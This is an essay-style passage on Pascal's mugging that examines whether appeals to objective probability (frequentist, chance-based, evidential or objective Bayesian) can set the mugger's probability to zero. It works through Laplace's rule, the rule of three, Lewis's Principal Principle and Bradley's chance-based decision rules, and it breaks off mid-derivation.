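# Whether objective probability resolves Pascal's mugging, and the undefined product of zero and infinity

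## Pascal's mugging and the calculation behind it

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. A stranger asks for something small, such as five dollars, and either promises an enormous benefit in return or threatens an enormous harm if refused. Hardly anyone would believe him. But the standard rule for choosing under uncertainty multiplies the size of a stake by its probability, and if the stake is big enough, the product exceeds the value of five dollars even when the story is wildly improbable. One should therefore pay under that rule. Paying seems absurd to most people, and the puzzle is to find which step in the calculation is wrong, if any.

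Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, named the case in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom retold it as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). The name plays on Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that one should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite, but the mugging does not require an infinite reward.

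### Expected utility, credence and unbounded value

Decision theorists call the rule expected utility theory. A utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the person choosing. To get the expected utility of an option, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, use a coin bet as their example. Heads pays $10, tails costs $1, and the bettor values every dollar at its face value:

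Take the bet: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5
Decline the bet: (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 0) = 0

Since 4.5 is more than 0, she should take the bet.

The probabilities in such a sum usually stand for credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, so someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely has a credence of 0.5 in heads. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, the probabilities could also stand for objective chances, or for the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants. Bostrom's dialogue uses credences throughout, so someone who answers the mugger by appeal to objective probability is putting a different quantity into the same formula.

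The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rivals to expected utility, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), notes that standard theory assigns each outcome a real number as its value, so no outcome is infinitely good. The scale can still be unbounded, meaning that it has no finite upper or lower limit. Similarly, every whole number is finite, but there is no largest one. A person has unbounded utility if, for example, she counts two happy days as twice as good as one, 2,000 as twice as good as 1,000, and so on without end.

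Money is poorly suited to testing this, because an extra dollar is generally worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. A mugger who promised cash would have to raise his offer by larger and larger amounts to add the same utility each time. In both versions of the story, the stakes are lives or happy days instead.

### Five dollars against 3^^^^3 lives

In Yudkowsky's version, the stranger says that unless he gets five dollars, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a computer program that simulates and kills 3^^^^3 people. The threat could be true only if our world were a simulation running on a far larger computer and the stranger could contact whoever operates it.

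The arrows are a notation devised by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, in which each added arrow repeats the previous operation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3^3 is 27. Two arrows stack the exponents, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), or 3^27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing 7,625,597,484,987 threes. A tower of only four threes already equals a number with more than three trillion digits, while the number of atoms in the known universe, about 10^80, has 81 digits. The fourth arrow repeats the tower-building in a chain of 3^^^3 threes, with each new tower as tall as the number before it.

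Yudkowsky grants that the stranger's story is extremely improbable, and more so than its few words suggest, because so much that it leaves unstated would have to be true. But he thinks 3^^^^3 is large enough to outweigh the improbability. If the probability were a decimal point followed by as many zeros as the Bible has letters and then a 1, multiplying 3^^^^3 by it would remove only a few million digits. 3^^^^3 has more digits than anyone could count, so for practical purposes the product would still be 3^^^^3.

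He worried about an AI that assigns starting probabilities by a complexity prior, which makes a hypothesis more probable the shorter the computer program needed to specify it. The expression "3^^^^3" is six characters long, so a threat against 3^^^^3 people takes hardly any longer to describe than a threat against a thousand. The prior therefore makes it only a little less probable, even though the number of people at stake is too large to correspond to anything physical. A person would laugh off the threat. The AI has no separate sense of absurdity to check its code against, so tiny differences between tiny probabilities could determine everything it does, and the fate of the actual Earth would carry no weight in comparison.

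Yudkowsky thought the AI would be wrong. "I'd sooner question my grasp of 'rationality' than give five dollars", he wrote. But he could not say what criterion he was using to judge the answer wrong, and he left the problem open for philosophers.

### A thousand quadrillion happy days

Bostrom's mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal to a character named Pascal. If Pascal hands over his wallet tonight, the mugger will bring back double its contents tomorrow. Pascal refuses, and refuses again when the mugger offers ten times the contents. The mugger then asks how likely he is to keep his word. Pascal suggests 1 in 1,000, and the mugger offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet.

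Pascal has a good answer to this, which is that his credence falls as the promised sum rises. His wallet holds 10 livres, and he gave a probability of 1 in 1,000 that the mugger would keep a promise to bring him 100. He thinks the mugger is much less likely to bring 20,000, a sum the man probably does not have.

The mugger gets around this by changing both what he offers and what he asks. He claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of utility, so his resources no longer limit what he can offer. Pascal puts the probability of these powers at one in a quadrillion (10^−15). The mugger then asks for the probability that he has the powers *and* will use them to deliver on any promise he makes tonight, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion (10^−16) before the mugger gives any figures.

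The 10 livres are worth one happy day to Pascal, which they agree to call 1 Util. A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days would be worth exactly 1 Util in expectation, a fair price for the wallet. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion:

10^−16 × 10^18 = 100

Pascal would give up one day for an expected hundred, a surplus of 99, which the mugger calls "nearly 100 Utils". Pascal has already said that his utility is unbounded, that he is not averse to risk and that he does not value later days less than earlier ones. He can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

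The particular figures don't matter much. Had Pascal said one in 10^100, a promise of 10^102 days would have produced the same surplus.

### The argument in premises

Write *p* for the person's credence that paying will bring the payoff, *V* for the value of the payoff and *c* for the cost of paying. Expected utility favours paying when *p* × *V* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *V* is greater than *c*/*p*. The argument then needs four premises:

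1. The credence *p* is greater than zero.
2. Value has no upper limit, so for any amount of value some possible outcome is worth more.
3. The mugger may name the payoff after hearing the credence, and naming it does not change the credence.
4. One should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

Because *p* is positive, *c*/*p* is finite. By premise 2 there is an outcome worth more than that number, by premise 3 the mugger can promise it, and by premise 4 the person should pay. So for every positive credence, however small, there is a promise of finite value that makes it rational to hand over the money. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

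The zero-probability reply denies premise 1. If *p* is zero, the derivation stops at its first step, because there is no number *c*/*p* for the mugger to exceed. Nintil's essay *Pascal's mugging* considers a blunt form of this reply, which declares that there is no Seventh Dimension and gives the mugger's story the same probability as 2 + 2 equalling something other than 4, but expresses doubt that this is justified.

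Premise 3 lets the mugger name his number second, an advantage that is easy to miss. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, illustrates it with a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first. In a second version, the first player names *n*, the second names *m*, and the second wins if *m* × 1/*n* is greater than 1. This is equivalent to the first game, and it is the game Pascal plays in the alley, with 1/*n* as his credence and *m* as the promise. Premise 3 also holds that Pascal's credence stays fixed, which depends on the mugger's last question having asked about any promise whatever. Yudkowsky's stranger speaks first and never asks for a credence, so that version must instead assume that no reasonable credence shrinks as fast as 3^^^^3 grows.

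Because that stranger makes a threat, his case also requires premise 2 to cover bad outcomes, with no limit on how bad they can be. The payoff is then the harm that paying him would prevent.

The problem can arise without a mugger. Hájek and Jackson point out that a random person in a stadium, who has said nothing, also has some probability of repaying a gift of one's wallet with a fortune. If that probability is positive and the imagined fortune is large enough, one should offer the wallet unasked, and then do the same with the next person. A rule against heeding threats would not help, because nobody has made a threat.

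### Why the mugging is not Pascal's Wager

The Wager has a similar shape but a different number in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* sets it out in a decision table, where *p* is the person's probability that God exists and *f*1, *f*2 and *f*3 are finite values that need no further specification:

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) |
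|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f*1 |
| Wager against God | *f*2 | *f*3 |

By the usual convention, infinity times any positive real number is infinity. Wagering for God therefore has infinite expected utility for every positive *p*, and wagering against God has only a finite one. The matching table for Bostrom's mugging, in happy days, looks like this:

| | Mugger delivers (probability 10^−16) | Mugger does not deliver |
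|---|---|---|
| Hand over the wallet | 10^18 − 1 | −1 |
| Keep the wallet | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the mugger's calculation is finite. The Wager's infinite payoff outweighs every positive credence, however small, so Pascal did not need to ask his readers how confident they were. No finite payoff can do that, so the mugger has to fit his promise to his victim's credence. Here the promise is 1 followed by eighteen zeros.

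Unbounded utility is compatible with continuity, one of the usual axioms of standard theory, but infinite utility is not, so the standard theory doesn't apply to it. Continuity requires that if a person ranks A below B and B below C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Hájek and Jackson explain how infinite salvation violates this. Someone who values salvation infinitely prefers any nonzero chance of it to a sure dollar, but prefers the dollar when the chance is zero, so no gamble between salvation and nothing is worth exactly a dollar to her. The mugger's offer doesn't have this problem, because a one in 10^18 chance of 10^18 happy days is worth exactly one happy day. Likewise, a one in 3^^^^3 chance of 3^^^^3 lives is worth one expected life.

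In Bostrom's dialogue, shortly before giving in, Pascal confesses doubts about the mathematics of infinity and wonders whether infinite values exist. The mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Yudkowsky thought the finite case was harder than Pascal's Wager. One can object to the Wager that rival gods offer rival infinite rewards, which cancel because one infinity is as large as another. When the stakes are finite but huge, a slight difference in probability between two opposite stories leaves a vast difference in expected value.

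According to the zero-probability reply, probabilities are objective, and the objective probability that the mugger will do what he says is zero, so one may ignore him. The common objection is that the stake is infinite, or effectively infinite, and that zero times infinity is undefined. On this view, the calculation has no result, so the reply doesn't settle whether to pay.

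## What "objective probability" can mean, and whether any meaning gives zero

The zero-probability reply is usually made in passing, and no journal article appears to defend it at length. The usual argument is that nobody has ever seen such a threat come true, so its frequency is 0 and its probability is too. In the blog post *Pascal's Mugging Is Silly*, Briggs instead argues for zero from what a sane person would conclude about the mugger. The Effective Altruism Forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* comes closest to a sustained defence, but it recommends a choice of starting probabilities and doesn't claim that they are objective.

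In its strongest form, the reply is that anyone who has established an objective probability must match her credence to it, so if the threat's objective probability is exactly zero, her credence should be zero too. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) applies this rule to Descartes' demon, an imaginary being who deceives people about everything. Someone who has proven or assumed that the demon's objective probability is zero must also give it a subjective probability of zero.

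The reply's doubtful claim is that the probability is zero, and whether that is right depends on what "objective probability" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes three concepts: how strongly the evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in it, and a physical quantity that exists whatever anyone thinks. In the reply, "objective probability" could mean either evidential support or physical probability, and philosophers have developed several versions of each.

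### A million unfulfilled threats

Finite frequentism, the simplest version, identifies the probability of an outcome with the proportion of actual cases in which it occurs. Suppose a million strangers have claimed magic powers and demanded money, and none did what he said. The frequency is 0 out of 1,000,000, so the probability is 0 by definition.

The definition has a serious drawback, because it makes a misleading sample impossible. By this definition, a coin tossed only once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. Statisticians usually treat an observed frequency as evidence about an underlying rate, and the two can differ. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) works out an example in which an event has a true probability of 0.005. The probability that it never occurs in 1,000 trials is about 0.0067, and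 in that case the observed rate is exactly zero. With rarer events, this is common. If one in ten million muggers were genuine, a run of a million threats would contain no genuine one about 90% of the time.

How large could the underlying rate be after a million failures? Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success on the next trial is

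(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

After no successes in a million trials, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/1,000,002, or about one in a million, that the next trial will succeed. Laplace's own example was the sunrise. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) report in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that his rule puts the probability that the sun won't rise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215, based on some five thousand years of sunrises.

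The "rule of three" gives an upper limit instead of an estimate. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) sets out the derivation. If the true rate is *θ*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *θ*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 finds the rate at which such a run would be a one-in-twenty surprise. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that log(1 − *θ*) is close to −*θ* when *θ* is small, gives

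*nθ* ≈ −log(0.05) ≈ 3

so *θ* is about 3/*n*. After a million failures, the 95% upper limit is three in a million. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that they looked for and didn't find. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30, and warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment never causes the effect.

A defender of the reply could reasonably object that Laplace's rule is biased against him. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the rule gives zero probability to any claim that every future case will conform. It therefore gives zero probability to "no such threat will ever come true", and after a million failures it gives even odds that at least one of the next 1,000,001 threats will be genuine. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed an alternative that allows universal claims to have positive probability.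 Suppose we put half our initial probability on "never" and spread the other half evenly over all possible rates. After *n* failures, the probability of "never" rises to (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), and the probability that the next threat is genuine falls to 1/(*n* + 2)^2. After a million failures, that second probability is about one in a trillion.

Bostrom's mugger offered 10^18 happy days in return for one. Here is what each method makes of his offer:

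| Method | Probability after a million failures | Probability × 10^18 days |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 0 | 0 |
| Half the starting probability on "never" | about 10^−12 | about a million |
| Laplace's rule | about 10^−6 | about a trillion |
| Rule of three (upper limit) | 3 × 10^−6 | 3 trillion |

The last row is an upper limit, and the true figure could be anywhere below it, including zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three can overstate the rates of unobserved side effects. But the data can't rule out the values below the limit. Lowering the limit to one happy day would take 3 × 10^18 failures, the number there would be if eight billion people each received a threat every second for about twelve years. The mugger could then raise the limit tenfold by offering ten times as much.

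These calculations also assume that the threats are independent trials with the same fixed probability of success. Laplace's rule further assumes that every possible rate was equally probable before any observations. These assumptions don't fit muggers very well, because we learn little about a real wizard, if there is one, from a million pranksters. Laplace's rule also uses only the count. *A Natural Law of Succession* (1995) ridicules this by calculating that, under the rule, it would take more than 110 billion millennia to become as confident that there are no elephants on Mars as Laplace was that the sun would rise the next day.

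One in a million is surely far too high a probability for a man who says he comes from the Seventh Dimension. Pascal's own figure was ten billion times lower. But it is too high because of what people know about physics and confidence tricks, and that knowledge doesn't come from counting muggers.

### Which threats to count

To count cases, one has to decide which ones belong together. This is the reference-class problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a man who wants to know his probability of living to 80. The proportion who reach 80 differs among males, non-smokers and philosophy professors, and he is all three, so frequentism gives him several answers and no way to pick one.

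The mugger also belongs to several groups. Muggers sometimes carry out their threats, so the frequency of threats carried out among all muggings is well above zero. Among threats that involve magic, it is zero. Bostrom's mugger may be the only one who has offered exactly 1,000 quadrillion happy days, and his offer has no outcome to count until tomorrow.

The reply therefore can't get a probability of zero from either a broad or a narrow class. A broad class contains successes, so the frequency isn't zero. Narrowing the class removes the successes but also most of the failures, which raises the upper limit on the rate. If only a hundred people had ever made a threat of this size and none had carried it out, the rule of three would allow a rate of up to 3%.

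Hájek (2023), in *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*, suggests that the right reference class for the man who wants to reach 80 is the one that takes account of everything relevant, but adds that it is unclear what counts as relevant without already appealing to probabilities. *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) defends a version of frequentism that derives probabilities from fundamental physics, and replies to the reference-class problem and other objections. It also grants that an account of subjective probabilities is needed alongside the objective ones. This is a large concession here, because the mugger exploits the victim's subjective probability.

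### A long-run frequency of zero

Hypothetical frequentists deal with small samples by imagining that the trials go on forever. The probability of an outcome is then its limiting frequency, the value its relative frequency would approach in an infinite series. We can't establish that value from any actual record, because any finite run of results is compatible with any limit.

Even if the limiting proportion of honest muggers were zero, some muggers could be telling the truth. *Reconstruction of finite Quasi-Probability and Probability from Principles* (2026) describes a coin that lands heads on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and tails on all the others. There are 11 heads in the first 1,024 tosses and 21 in the first 1,048,576, and the proportion of heads keeps shrinking towards zero. If honest muggers turned up in the same pattern as the heads, there would be infinitely many of them,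 but the probability of meeting one would still be 0.

It would also be a mistake to ignore them, because they can affect long-run results. The same work connects the coin to a printer that starts by alternating between 0 and 1. Each time the coin lands heads, the printer switches between alternating and printing only 0s. If heads never came up, half of the printed symbols would be 0s. If heads comes up on tosses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its limiting frequency is zero, but the proportion of 0s stays above a half and never converges.

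The stakes can have a similar effect. Suppose that muggers number 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are genuine, and that each genuine mugger pays out ten happy days times his place in the queue, so the first pays 10, the second 20 and the fourth 40. Someone who pays every mugger always averages at least ten happy days per mugger, even though the proportion of genuine ones tends to zero. This result depends on the payoffs growing without limit, as the mugger's promises can. With a fixed payoff, the average would tend to zero too.

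The limiting frequency also depends on the order of the queue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses coin tosses to show that rearranging an infinite series can change its limiting frequency to any value from 0 to 1. If the same muggers lined up so that genuine ones alternated with frauds, the probability of a genuine one would be a half. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, avoided part of the difficulty by denying that single cases have probabilities. He thought "probability of death" meant nothing when applied to one person. On his view, a single mugger's promise has no probability either, which is different from having a probability of zero.

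### Physical chance

Other philosophers do assign objective probabilities to single cases. On a single-case propensity theory, a chance measures how strongly a physical situation tends to produce a result on a particular occasion, such as the decay of one radium atom within a year. This theory doesn't require us to choose a class of muggers.

Interpreting objective probability as chance seems to be an easy way to get the zero that the reply needs. If the world is deterministic, its present state and the laws of nature already fix whether Pascal will get his happy days. The philosopher David Lewis held that determinism rules out chances strictly between 0 and 1. On his view, the chance in such a world that the mugger delivers is either 0 or 1, and almost everyone would bet on 0.

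But Pascal doesn't know that it is 0. In a deterministic world, "the chance is zero" is true exactly when "he will not deliver" is true, and Pascal is as unsure of one as of the other. He has a credence of 10^−16 that the mugger will deliver, so he has a credence of 10^−16 that the chance is 1. Averaging over the two possible chances gives

(1 − 10^−16) × 0 + 10^−16 × 1 = 10^−16

This is the number he started with. The objective probability may well be zero, but Pascal's credence hasn't changed. Whether he should act on the objective probability or on his credence is a separate question, but he can't determine the objective probability just by looking at the situation.

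Randomness in nature would make little difference. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley holds that chances change over time and that anything already settled has a chance of 0 or 1, a view he also attributes to Lewis. Whether the man in the alley comes from the Seventh Dimension was settled before he spoke. So if his claim has a chance at all, it is 0 or 1, even if atoms decay at random.

Some philosophers deny that determinism makes every chance 0 or 1. On a "best-system" account, the laws of nature are the theorems of whichever true theory best combines simplicity with informativeness, and the chances are the probabilities in that theory. Barry Loewer argues that such a theory may include probabilities for the initial conditions of the universe, so intermediate chances can exist in a deterministic world. Statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles, works this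 way. It tends to give bizarre events tiny probabilities rather than zero. For example, the probability of finding all the air in one half of a room is roughly 1 in 2^*N* for *N* molecules.

A more basic worry is that the mugger's powers may have no defined chance, not even a chance of zero. Bradley's formal framework contains one set of propositions that people can have beliefs about, and a narrower set on which chances are defined. Yudkowsky's stranger claims powers from outside a simulated world. If the claim is true, the physics we know describes only events inside the simulation. We can use that physics to calculate the chance that an atom decays, but not the chance that someone is operating the computer. The stranger's claim may therefore lie outside the narrower set. A defender of the reply can insist that known physics is complete, so nothing exists outside the world it describes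 and the chance is zero. That may be true, but it assumes that the stranger is lying.

Masrani, in *The Credence Assumption*, denies that rationality requires attaching numbers to beliefs, and lists Pascal's mugging among the paradoxes that arise from doing so. Masrani would make important decisions by discussion, advice and criticism instead. This avoids the calculation without setting any probability to zero. Critical rationalists, who follow the philosopher Karl Popper, apply probability to physical events and not to beliefs. But a commenter in the online discussion *Misc raw responses to a tract of critical rationalism* writes that if someone insisted on a figure, critical rationalists might say "0% or infinitesimal" for all their beliefs. An answer of zero wouldn't help against the mugger, because the belief that he is bluffing would also get zero.

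### What the evidence supports

Evidential probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim. Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes it from both chance and anyone's actual confidence. A proposed law of nature can be quite improbable on present evidence even though its chance of being true is 1. Conversely, the mugger's story could have a chance of 0 but a small positive probability on the evidence.

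Rudolf Carnap tried to turn evidential support into a branch of logic. He defined the support that evidence *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* as

*m*(*h* and *e*) / *m*(*e*)

where *m* is a starting measure over all the complete descriptions of a simple world. Provided that *m*(*e*) is positive, the ratio is zero only if *m*(*h* and *e*) is zero. This happens when the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, or when the starting measure gave no weight to their being true together.

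Experience of past failures doesn't produce a zero in Carnap's later system. There, if an outcome has occurred *s*_*j* times in *s* cases and there are *k* possible kinds of outcome, the probability that it occurs next is

(*s*_*j* + *λ*/*k*) / (*s* + *λ*)

The positive number *λ* controls how slowly one learns from experience. For an outcome that has never occurred, *s*_*j* is 0 but *λ*/*k* is positive, so the resulting probability is always positive. With three kinds of outcome and *λ* = 3, the mugger's probability after a million failures is again about one in a million. To bring the expected value of his 10^18 days below one day, *λ* would have to be below about three trillionths. Critics have long objected that any particular value of *λ* is arbitrary, and a value chosen to defeat the mugger would be more arbitrary than most.

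Briggs offers premises that would make the probability exactly zero. He holds that an event has no probability by itself, only a probability given some evidence. If *Y* is "the mugger will give me what he promised" and *E* is the evidence, then on his view Pr(*Y* | *E*) exists but Pr(*Y*) does not. When a stranger on the street offers to turn $100 into $200 overnight, Briggs takes the evidence to be "This guy is a lunatic" and deduces that Pr(*Y* | *E*) = 0. He thinks a larger offer only adds to the evidence of lunacy. He agrees that the mugger would win if Pr(*Y*) existed and were positive. He also says the promise would be believable given evidence that the man has an honest face, that such people sometimes keep strange promises, and that he is able to keep this one, but he doubts that anyone would reason like that about 1,000 quadrillion happy days.

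He is right that a probability depends on evidence, and Carnap and Williamson would both agree. The deduction is the weak part. "This guy is a lunatic" doesn't contradict "he will give me $200", since a lunatic can have $200 and hand it over. To get exactly zero, *E* has to include something that rules the promise out, such as "nobody can hand out happy days by magic". Pascal may accept that premise and still not be certain of it. Suppose that on the rest of his evidence there is a one-in-a-trillion probability that it is false, and that, if it is false, there is a one-in-10,000 probability that this man can and will deliver. Then

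(1 − 10^−12) × 0 + 10^−12 × 10^−4 = 10^−16

and the mugger has the same opening as before. Briggs himself hedges at the crucial point. Each item of evidence, he writes, would lead to a probability of 0 "or close to that", depending on how one phrased it. Close to zero is all the mugger needs.

Williamson's theory provides a better argument for zero, probably the best there is. He holds that a person's evidence is exactly what she knows. If Pascal knows that nobody can hand out happy days by magic, then this is part of his evidence. It contradicts the mugger's story, so the story's evidential probability is exactly 0. Many people would say they know this, and that isn't obviously arrogant.

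The trouble is that this theory gives many other propositions a probability of 1 too. If Pascal knows that his horse is in the stable, the probability that it is there is 1, and he would maximize expected utility by betting his life on it to win a penny. Most people would refuse the bet, and many would say that they no longer knew where the horse was once so much depended on it. If high stakes can remove knowledge, the mugger can remove Pascal's by naming a large enough number. If they can't, defenders of the theory need to explain why Pascal shouldn't take the bet about the horse. Andrew Bacon has argued on other grounds that identifying evidence with knowledge has puzzling results.

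### Rational starting probabilities

Objective Bayesians hold that a rational person's evidence largely determines her credences. The most extreme accept the Uniqueness Thesis, that each body of evidence permits exactly one credence in any claim. "The objective probability of the threat" would then be the credence a fully rational person would have in it, and the reply would have to show that this credence is zero.

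The older principle of indifference gives equal probabilities to alternatives that the evidence doesn't distinguish, so its answers depend on how one lists the alternatives. The probability that the mugger delivers everything he promised is a half if the list is that he delivers or doesn't, but a third if the list is that he delivers all, some or none of it. These numbers are absurd, since we have plenty of evidence against him, but the principle never gives zero to an alternative on a finite list.

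Jon Williamson, a present-day objective Bayesian, first requires credences to fit the evidence and then requires them to be as non-committal as the evidence allows. A standard measure of this is entropy,

−Σ *p*_*i* log *p*_*i*

which is highest when the probability is spread evenly. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the evidence consists of the million failed threats and confines the probability to somewhere between 0 and three in a million. The least committal value in that range is the one closest to a half, so the rule selects three in a million. Far from dismissing the mugger, it gives him the highest probability that the evidence permits. Our actual evidence is much richer and would lower the ceiling a great deal, but the rule returns zero only if the evidence has already lowered the ceiling to zero.

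Zero is easiest to get on the most subjective view. Orthodox subjective Bayesians ask only that credences obey the probability calculus and change in the standard way with new evidence. These rules allow a person to begin with a credence of zero in the mugger's powers, but they allow 0.9 too. Some Bayesians also accept regularity, the principle that only impossible claims may have probability zero, which would rule out a credence of zero unless the mugger's powers are impossible.

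In the "dogmatic" solution, we use this kind of freedom to choose starting probabilities that fall in proportion to the size of the effect a scenario would let us have, with zero for scenarios in which we could influence an infinite amount of utility. The zero doesn't apply to Bostrom's mugger, who said his powers were finite. The solution instead relies on giving his offer a small positive probability that shrinks as he raises it.

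## Whether to act on the chances or on one's beliefs about them

Suppose the defender of the zero-probability reply is right that the mugger is a fraud and the chance that he will deliver is exactly zero. Anyone who pays him gets nothing in return and would have done better to refuse. This may suggest that one should act only on the true chances. Richard Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, cites philosophers who have argued along these lines that someone who acts on inaccurate probabilities may fail to maximize her expected benefit, however well those probabilities fit her evidence.

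This is a fair account of which act is in fact better, but Pascal can't use it because he doesn't know the chance. In the letter *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani quotes an example of the difference from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*. Last week there seemed to be a risk that a frayed cable would make a lift fall. The risk dropped to zero when someone inspected the cable and found it was fine. The cable had been fine all along, but riding in the lift before the inspection would still have been foolish.

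### The Principal Principle

The best-known account of how chances should affect credences is Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). In his coin example, if you are sure that the chance of heads is 50%, your credence that the coin will land heads should also be 50%. It should stay at 50% even if you learn that the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, as long as you remain sure of the chance, because past tosses are relevant to the next one only through what they indicate about the chance. But if the toss has already happened and a reliable witness tells you that it was heads, your credence should be close to 100%, even though the chance just before the toss was 50%. Lewis calls evidence like the record of past tosses admissible, and evidence like the witness's report inadmissible.

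His Principal Principle generalizes these answers:

*C*(*A* | *XE*) = *x*

Here *C* is a reasonable person's credence before she has any evidence, *X* is the proposition that the chance of *A* is *x*, and *E* is any admissible evidence compatible with *X*. The vertical bar means "given". So one should believe *A* to degree *x*, given that the chance of *A* is *x* and any admissible evidence.

Usually people aren't sure what the chance is. In Lewis's last question, you have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be

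(0.27 × 0.50) + (0.22 × 0.35) + (0.51 × 0.80) = 0.62

The general rule takes two steps. Let *X*1, *X*2 and so on be the rival hypotheses about the chance of *A*, with *x*1, *x*2 and so on as the chances they specify. Exactly one hypothesis is true, so the ordinary rules of probability give

*C*(*A* | *E*) = Σ *C*(*A* | *X*_*i* *E*) × *C*(*X*_*i* | *E*)

By the Principal Principle, the first factor in each term is just *x*_*i*, so

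*C*(*A* | *E*) = Σ *x*_*i* × *C*(*X*_*i* | *E*)

This is the expected chance, the average of the possible chances weighted by one's credence in each. The true chance is one of them, and it gets no extra weight for being true.

Lewis warned against reading the *x* in his principle as "the chance of *A*, whatever that is", because *x* stands for a particular number. On that reading, anyone looking at a coin that is in fact fair would have to believe in heads to degree 50%, even if she had excellent reasons to think the coin was biased, which Lewis calls absurd. People make the same substitution when they argue that Pascal's credence should be zero because the mugger's chance of delivering is zero. The principle implies only that Pascal's credence should be zero if he is *certain* that the chance is zero.

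Lewis's formula later needed a repair because of a technical problem called undermining. Bostrom's *A Subjectivist Theory of Objective Probability* describes the repair, which makes no practical difference to the examples here.

### A billion to one against

Suppose a woman has a credence of 10^−9, or one in a billion, that the mugger's powers are real. If they are real, she thinks, there is a chance of 0.1 that he will do what he promises. If they aren't, the chance is 0. Her credence that he will deliver should be

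(10^−9 × 0.1) + ((1 − 10^−9) × 0) = 10^−10

He promises to save 10^12 lives, a trillion, if she hands over her money. The expected number of lives saved is

10^−10 × 10^12 = 100

On this calculation she should pay, since a hundred lives are worth far more than the contents of a wallet.

She is 99.9999999% confident that the chance of delivery is zero, and we can suppose she is right. Her calculation already includes that zero in the second term of the sum, which contributes nothing but doesn't cancel the first. Becoming more confident would help only until the mugger raised his promise to match. A large enough promise will always sway her unless she gives the zero-chance hypothesis a credence of exactly 1.

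### If she knows that the chance is zero

Someone who does have that certainty can refuse without calculating anything. Bradley argues that chances guide action directly, as well as through belief, by a principle he calls Choice from Chance. He illustrates it with two $5 bets on next month's rainfall. The first pays $10 if more than 5 mm of rain falls, and the second pays $10 if it doesn't. If you know that the chance of more than 5 mm is above a half, you should take the first bet.

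More formally, let *A* and *A** be two acts with the same two possible outcomes, *G* and *B*, and suppose you prefer *G*. If you are certain that the chances are given by *ch*, then *A* is at least as good a choice as *A** exactly when

*ch*(*G* | *A*) ≥ *ch*(*G* | *A**)

When Pascal is certain that the mugger will not deliver, the only outcomes left are that he keeps his wallet or loses it for nothing. Refusing gives him a chance of 1 of keeping it and paying gives him a chance of 0, so he should refuse however much the mugger promises.

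Stochastic dominance extends the idea to acts with more than two outcomes. One act dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and a higher chance for some level. In another of Bradley's examples, an urn holds 1 red ball, 10 black balls and 89 white ones. Two lottery tickets both pay $1,000 for a red ball, but the first also pays $10 for a black ball and the second pays $10 for a white one. The second ticket dominates:

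| Chance of winning at least | First ticket | Second ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $10 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| $0 | 1 | 1 |

Bradley derives stochastic dominance from Choice from Chance and the assumption that one should rank acts by expected utility. He first considers bets that pay one unit of utility if some proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Choice from Chance requires a person who knows the chances to rank these bets by the chances of the propositions, while expected utility requires her to rank them by her credences. For the two rankings always to agree, her credences must order the propositions as the chances do, and if there are enough propositions to bet on, her credences must equal the chances. Choice from Chance also implies that the value of choosing an act equals the desirability of the distribution of chances it produces.

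It follows that the expected utility of an act is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its known chance. Call the values *v*1 to *v*_*n*, from best to worst, and let *S*_*i* be the chance of getting *v*_*i* or better. Some algebra turns the sum into

*v*_*n* + (*v*1 − *v*2)*S*1 + (*v*2 − *v*3)*S*2 + … + (*v*_(*n*−1) − *v*_*n*)*S*_(*n*−1)

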